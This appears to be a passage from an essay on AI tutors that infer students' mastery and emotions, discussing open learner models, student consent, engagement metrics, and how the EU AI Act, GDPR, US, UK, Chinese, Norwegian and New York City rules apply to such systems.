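If a mistaken profile keeps Ana on easier equations, she may never learn that harder ones were available, and so have no chance to refuse the decision. This could limit her more than an unwanted hint, which she can at least see and close. There is little direct evidence of how often students are held back this way. Neither group in the Taipei trial chose its own problems, so the trial didn't test what students lose by having no choice.

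An open learner model makes the estimate visible to the student. Versions differ in what she can do about it:

- In a view-only model, she can see that the tutor puts her mastery of brackets at 40 per cent, but she can change this only by doing more problems.
- In an editable model, she can change the figure herself.
- In a negotiated model, she can dispute the figure and the tutor has to respond.

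*AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) describes a negotiated model by Mabbott and Bull. A student who disagrees with the system's estimate can propose a different value. If she and the system still disagree, she can answer a series of targeted questions to prove her point. Ana could correct a low estimate this way by solving three or four equations.

Evidence on the benefits is encouraging but general. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics* (2024) cites studies in which open models that let students choose tasks improved learning and trust. *RiPPLE* (2019), a paper by the developers of an online study platform, reports that opening the platform's model increased students' motivation and trust in its recommendations. But more trust is useful only if the model's estimates are accurate, because a student who trusts a wrong estimate is less likely to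 challenge it.

Negotiation works much better for estimates of knowledge than for estimates of feelings, because no set of questions can prove that Ana wasn't bored on Tuesday. Students also tend to misjudge what they have learned, so a tutor has reason to ask for evidence before raising a mastery estimate. Ana's own account of her boredom is usually better evidence than the tutor's estimate, so the tutor could let her correct or delete it. She might sometimes hide her boredom, but the tutor could still use her answers.

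### Can a child in a required class consent?

Consent means little unless a person understands what she is agreeing to and can refuse or change her mind without penalty. A thirteen-year-old could probably understand that an AI tutor uses a camera to estimate whether she is confused. It is harder to explain, even to adults, that the estimate is often wrong or that the school might later use it for something else.

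The bigger problem is that refusing is hard. Ana has to attend mathematics, and the person asking for her consent may also mark her work. If two students out of 25 refuse, everyone may notice. A camera that films the whole room can't easily leave one student out, which is why Han and colleagues prefer sensing on each student's own device. Even where a parent's permission is legally enough, it doesn't mean that Ana has chosen to take part.

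An opt-out without penalty would need to give a student the same lessons, hints and attention from the teacher, with no record that marks her as uncooperative. A school has little reason to use sensing unless it helps students learn, but if it does help, those who refuse it lose that benefit. At present that loss looks small, because trials of adapting to feelings have shown no reliable gain and a tutor can adapt to what students know from their answers alone. It is therefore reasonable to leave cameras off unless a student turns them on, instead of relying on her to object.

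Asking students for permission repeatedly would let them change their minds, but they might start clicking through the requests without thinking. Agreement by most of a class also doesn't count as agreement by the rest. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 61 per cent found help based on their learning process mostly or completely acceptable, while 8 per cent did not find it acceptable, which would be two students in a class of 25.

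### Engagement as the wrong target

Even if students can make every choice about hints and cameras, the tutor's designers may be pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a company adjusts its tutor to maximise engaged concentration, as measured by a detector. If that detector counts problems attempted and correct answers, as the one for ASSISTments did, the tutor could raise a student's engagement score by setting short, easy problems. Watching the student might also raise the score, since students appeared to concentrate slightly more on days when observers were present.

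Making work easier can also improve performance only until the help stops. The chess players with the button did better during training games and worse when tested alone. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, students with either a hint-based tutor or unrestricted ChatGPT scored higher on a 90-minute programming exercise than students without AI, but neither group gained significantly more knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people did better at first with an AI's help, then did much worse and gave up sooner once they lost it. The paper warns against assistants designed only for short-term helpfulness.

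Engagement and learning can go together. In Taipei, the students who learned more also spent longer on their problems, and the chess players who learned less played fewer games. But time and concentration are useful only as clues to learning, and they become less reliable once a company tries to maximise them. A better target is what students can do without the tutor some weeks later. A test of this kind showed that the gap between the two groups of chess players had lasted.

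## What does the law allow?

The European Union's AI Act bans schools from using a tutor that reads confusion from Ana's face, even if she consents. The ban probably doesn't stop a tutor from inferring confusion from her clicks or messages. Outside the EU, most laws on biometric data control how software identifies people, so they often don't cover software that only estimates how a student feels.

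### The European ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Four conditions have to hold together:

- A company sells an AI system or puts it into service, or someone uses it.
- The system infers a person's emotions.
- This happens in a workplace or an educational institution.
- The system isn't intended for medical or safety reasons.

Both the company that makes a tutor and the school that uses it can break the rule. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets each condition, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

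The Commission limits the article to systems that use biometric data, though the article itself doesn't mention such data. The limit comes from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's examples include faces, voices, keystrokes, eye tracking, heartbeats and EEG.

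The Act's examples of emotions include happiness, embarrassment and satisfaction, but not confusion or boredom. The list is not exhaustive, however, and the Commission wants "emotion" to be interpreted broadly. The Commission treats measuring employees' boredom as prohibited unless a lapse in concentration would be dangerous, and says a school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention.

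The ban doesn't cover detecting physical states such as pain and fatigue, or merely noting a smile or a frown. A program could count Ana's frowns, but it couldn't infer from them that she is confused. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that signs of pain or fatigue can look like emotions. The ban allows a camera to report tired students, but in practice the camera may be detecting bored ones.

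The ban covers public and private institutions, students of any age, and online lessons. In the Commission's example, a person may learn a language at home with an app that recognises emotions, but a school may not require its students to use that app.

### The exceptions and the penalties

The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, and the European Commission also accepts emotion recognition that assists students with autism or improves access for blind or deaf people. The Commission does not accept systems that monitor students' well-being, motivation or satisfaction with learning, or that look for burnout or depression. The safety exception applies only to protecting life and health, so it might cover a training workshop with dangerous machines but would not cover an algebra lesson. Even then, the school has to show that no less intrusive method would work,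 and it can't reuse the data for anything else.

EU law makes no exception for consent, for processing on the student's own laptop, or for deleting the results after the lesson. So the opt-in sensing that Han and colleagues proposed would be unlawful in an EU school if it inferred a student's emotions from her face.

In one of the Commission's examples, a school may use emotion recognition in role-play, for instance to train actors or teachers, if the results can't affect anyone's evaluation or certification. Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, infers from this that the ban applies only where the output can affect a learner's legal or factual situation. A developer who argued that a private estimate, used once to choose a hint, has no such effect would seem to have a weak case. Actors practise expressing emotion, so the estimate is feedback on the skill they are learning, whereas Ana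 is learning algebra and the tutor would change her lesson because of how she looked.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with €2 million in turnover could face at most €140,000. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined, so a state school might pay nothing.

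As of early December 2026, no regulator seems to have published a decision against a school or tutoring company under the ban. The nearest precedent is a 2022 case under data protection law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's regulator found that Budapest Bank had broken several data protection rules by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The regulator stressed that employees were vulnerable because they were in a subordinate position, which applies at least as well to schoolchildren.

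### Five designs

The table applies the Commission's reading to five tutors that a school might require students to use. The answers for eye tracking and click logs are partly inference, because no example in the guidelines settles them.

| Design | Biometric data? | Does the ban apply? | Where the doubt lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam confusion detector | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Eye tracking that infers attention | Yes | Probably | Whether attention alone is an emotion |
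| Keystroke rhythm that infers frustration | Yes | Yes | Whether biometric data must identify someone |
| Click-log boredom detector | Probably not | Probably not | Whether the timing of actions counts |
| Chatbot that reads confusion from text | No | No | What happens when the student speaks |

Renaming the webcam detector's output wouldn't make it lawful, because the Commission says that companies can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. Nanjing University's heads-up rate would have been harder to judge in Europe. A raised head is an obvious movement, and counting raised heads is lawful unless someone uses the count to infer interest.

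Eye tracking is harder to classify. The European Commission allows a school to track students' gaze during an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden material, but prohibits using the same software to detect anxiety. A detector of mind wandering falls between these cases because it infers whether a student is thinking about the work, not how she feels. The Commission's example about interest and attention doesn't quite settle whether such a detector is allowed, because the Commission assumes there that the school is using an emotion recognition system. A company could argue that attention is a mental process, not an emotion, but it would need a court to reject the most natural reading of that example.

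Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers inferring intentions, such as an intention to cheat or drop out. Article 5(1)(f) names only emotions, and the Future of Privacy Forum concludes that intentions seem to fall outside it. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority say the ban does cover intentions, and the Commission bases this on the definition of emotion recognition systems. Kupiec agrees that intentions are covered, and would apply the ban to exam software that labels a student as likely to be planning to look off-screen. However, he wrongly states that the article covers intentions explicitly.

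Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban explicitly covers inferring emotion from the way someone types. The dispute is over the definition of biometric data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data is biometric only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The AI Act omits that requirement, but under one of its recitals the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If courts applied the GDPR's narrower definition, a webcam that estimated confusion but couldn't identify anyone could also escape the ban. That would remove most of the ban's effect, which is a good reason to expect courts to reject the narrower definition.

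A click-log detector uses right and wrong answers, hint requests and the seconds between actions. The Commission describes behavioural biometrics as distinctive movements, gestures and motor skills, which doesn't cover choosing a wrong answer. A forty-second pause is less clear, because keystroke analysis, a behavioural biometric, also measures time. But keystroke timing reflects how a person's fingers move, while Ana's pause mostly reflects whatever she was doing between two steps of an equation. Adding the speed of her mouse or the pressure of her clicks would make the ban much more likely to apply.

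Text is the easiest case, because both the Commission and Kupiec place it outside the ban. For speech, the answer depends on what the tutor analyses. A tutor that judged from Ana's voice that she was anxious would be using biometric data, while one that analysed only a transcript of her words would have a much better defence. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers systems for which the ability to infer emotions is only a secondary function. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that this ability may be enough for the ban to apply when a company puts a system on the market. That could be a problem for tutors built on general-purpose models that accept sound and video.

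These distinctions depend on where an estimate came from and hardly at all on what happens to it. The ban stops a school from using a tutor that reads boredom from Ana's face for twenty seconds and then deletes the estimate, but it probably wouldn't stop the school from storing "often bored" on her profile for a year if the tutor inferred that from her clicks.

### When a tutor assesses learning or steers it

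The AI Act also lists high-risk uses, which are lawful but carry extra duties. In education, the list covers systems that decide on admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. Evaluating outcomes counts as high-risk even when the software uses the result only to steer the student's learning, as a tutor does when it estimates Ana's mastery of brackets and picks her next equation.

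These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. From then, a company selling such a tutor will have to manage its risks, check that its training data is suitably representative, document how it works, keep automatic logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. Schools will have to follow the company's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and tell students when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Public schools will also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

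The requirement for representative data is directly relevant to the detectors that failed rural students. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the company must declare in the instructions, but it sets no minimum, so a school might still buy a weak detector.

The list exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, and a tutor with a stored learner model almost certainly does. The same is not true of a chatbot that answers a question about photosynthesis without assessing the student. *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (Stan, 2026) distinguishes AI used on pupils, which the Act regulates, from AI that pupils use themselves.

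A boredom detector that used only clicks and changed only the tutor's encouraging messages could still fall outside most of these duties, because it might neither infer emotions from biometric data nor evaluate what anyone had learned. In practice, it would usually be part of a tutor that also estimates knowledge, and the duties would cover that tutor.

### What data protection law requires meanwhile

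The GDPR already covers all five designs, because an estimate about an identifiable student is personal data even if it is wrong. A school needs a legal basis for each use, must collect no more data than it needs, and must tell students how it uses their data. If the risks are likely to be high, it must assess them in advance. Consent is a doubtful basis for a state school, since students can't easily refuse. Schools more often rely on their public task of teaching. A student can then object, and the school has to justify continuing.

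Kupiec argues that two principles are particularly hard for emotion recognition to satisfy. Fairness requires a school to respect what people reasonably expect and not to exploit unequal power. Accuracy requires data to be good enough for its purpose, but nobody can verify a claim that a student is bored. His argument is about biometric systems, but it applies equally to click logs. If only one alert in seven is right, a teacher might justify using an alert to offer a hint, but it would be much harder to justify keeping the alert on a student's record.

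The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes entirely by itself, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Setting the next equation probably doesn't have such an effect, but moving Ana to a lower class probably would.

### The United States

No US federal law bans schools from inferring students' emotions. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools that receive federal education funding. It lets parents inspect their child's education records, ask the school to correct inaccurate ones, and control some disclosures. These rights pass to the student at 18 or when she enters college.

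If a tutoring company stores a confusion score for a school under a student's name, the score is probably an education record under FERPA, the US student privacy law. The student's parents could ask to see it and dispute it, and if the school refused to change it, they could have a hearing and add a statement to the record. FERPA wouldn't stop the tutor from estimating confusion. It also lets schools share records with a contractor without parents' consent if the contractor does work the school would otherwise do itself and the school controls how the contractor uses the data. Families can't sue under FERPA, and the ultimate penalty, losing federal funds, is too severe to be a good deterrent for a single bad record.

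The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended it in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The amended rule's definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise a person, such as voiceprints, facial templates and gait patterns. The rule also requires companies to have a written policy on keeping data and forbids them from keeping children's information indefinitely.

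The new definition would cover a stored template of a child's face, but it might not cover a list of her muscle movements that couldn't identify her. Video of her face already counted as personal information, so a webcam tutor needs parental consent either way. Under the FTC's longstanding guidance, a school can consent on the parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. The amendment didn't add this guidance to the rule. COPPA protects only children under thirteen, so it doesn't cover Ana, who is thirteen.

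Some states go further:

- Illinois requires private companies to get written permission before collecting scans of face geometry or voiceprints, and people can sue them. A separate law requires schools to get a parent's permission and limits their use of biometric data to identification and preventing fraud.
- Florida forbids schools to collect students' biometric information, but the definition centres on characteristics used to identify someone.
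- New York banned facial recognition in schools in 2023. Its Education Law 2-d covers student data more generally. As New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* explains, every vendor must sign an agreement on handling student information, disclose what it collects and meet recognised security standards.

A state's law can therefore prohibit a camera that recognises Ana but may allow one that only guesses whether she is bored.

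### Britain and China

Britain has the same gap and no equivalent of the EU ban. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, schools in England and Wales need a parent's written consent to use a child's biometric information in an automated recognition system, and the child can refuse even if her parents agree. That is stronger protection than most American students have, but the Act covers systems that establish or verify identity, so the main limits on a confusion detector come from the UK's version of the GDPR. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the GDPR, warned organisations in 2022 that emotion analysis was immature and could discriminate.

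China's Personal Information Protection Law classes biometric data as sensitive, along with all personal information about children under 14. An organization may process sensitive data only for a specific purpose and with sufficient necessity, and it needs a parent's consent if the child is under 14. Rules on facial recognition that took effect in June 2025 add further limits, but they too concern identifying people. Legally, the 2018 classroom systems that photographed students every second would now have to meet a much stricter test. It is unclear whether schools apply that test, since Nanjing University's tender for face detection and a heads-up rate came years after the law.

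### Norway and New York City restrict AI for younger pupils

Two governments have recently restricted AI in schools for reasons that have little to do with sensing. Norway announced its rules in June 2026 for the school year starting in late August. According to KSL's *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school*, pupils aged 6 to 13 should generally not use AI, those aged 14 to 16 can use it cautiously under a teacher's supervision, and older students should learn to use it properly. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said AI could lead young children to skip important steps in their education.

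Whether Norway's guidance covers an older kind of tutor depends on what "AI" means. Universal-Sci's *Norway to restrict primary school pupils’ use of AI* refers to AI tools in general, while Digital Watch's *Norway restricts generative AI use in primary schools* describes national guidance on generative AI, which produces new text or images. If the guidance covers only generative AI, it would not affect a program that picks equations by Bayesian knowledge tracing. Either way, it is guidance that allows exceptions, so "ban" is too strong a word.

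New York City's policy is more explicit. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI that students use directly, from preschool to eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of those in the school system. *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (Chalkbeat, 2026) reports that the moratorium includes chatbots and tutors that respond to prompts, so it would cover a language-model tutor in Ana's class.

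The moratorium doesn't cover an algebra tutor without a language model, because the student restrictions apply specifically to generative AI. The recommended limit of 45 minutes a day of individual screen time in grades 6 to 8 would still apply. The city also forbids staff to use AI for grading, behaviour monitoring or placement decisions. An alert that a student is off task or gaming the system looks a lot like behaviour monitoring, so the policy could bar a dashboard that shows such alerts while allowing the tutor that generates them.

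The boundary has been hard to apply. *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (Chalkbeat, 2026) reports that the 38 products the city flagged included widely used reading and mathematics curriculums and a chatbot that the Education Department had built itself. Several companies said they didn't use the prohibited kind of AI. The department replied that it was restricting generative features, not necessarily whole products, and a few companies won approval by switching those features off. *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) lists the reading tutor Amira among the affected programs.

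High schools can apply to join five pilots, limited to 50,000 students in total. One uses Edia, which coaches students through mathematics step by step and asks them to explain their reasoning. Students can use it for at most 20 minutes a week and never as homework. Students with disabilities keep their assistive technology in every grade, and there are exceptions for students learning English. The city's software review covers privacy and security but not bias or teaching effectiveness, though New York City Public Schools has promised to expand it. In April 2027, an advisory coalition is due to recommend what happens next.

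The European and New York rules are nearly opposite. A school in Dublin could use a chatbot that infers confusion from a twelve-year-old's messages, but not a webcam that infers it from her face. In Brooklyn, the moratorium prohibits the chatbot, while a school could use the webcam only if it passed the privacy review and satisfied the rule on behaviour monitoring.

### Is the European ban justified?

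The AI Act's stated reasons for the ban include doubts about whether software can read emotions reliably, and the poor results from classroom cameras support those doubts. Some critics of the ban have pointed out that if this were the only reason, better detectors would eventually remove the case for it. Kupiec replies that the main reason is unequal power. A school can act on its estimate of a student's feelings, but the student can't refuse the monitoring or easily prove the estimate wrong, and greater accuracy would only make the surveillance more effective.

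The argument against the ban is that it treats very different uses alike. It forbids both a wall display that ranks students by attention and a private detector that Ana switches on herself because she finds it hard to ask for help. Outside the medical exception, shy students like her can't opt in, even if they would benefit from being noticed. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so European researchers can still study such tutors, but companies have little reason to fund work on a product they can't sell to schools.

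Given the weak trial results for tutors that respond to feelings, I think students lose little from the ban for now. Its distinction between faces and clicks is harder to defend, because detectors based on clicks are often no more accurate than those based on faces, and students have no more power to dispute them. The best reason for treating them differently is that a tutor has to record Ana's answers to teach her, but doesn't have to watch her face. That justifies collecting her clicks, but not turning them into a lasting record of her moods, which the ban leaves to data protection law.
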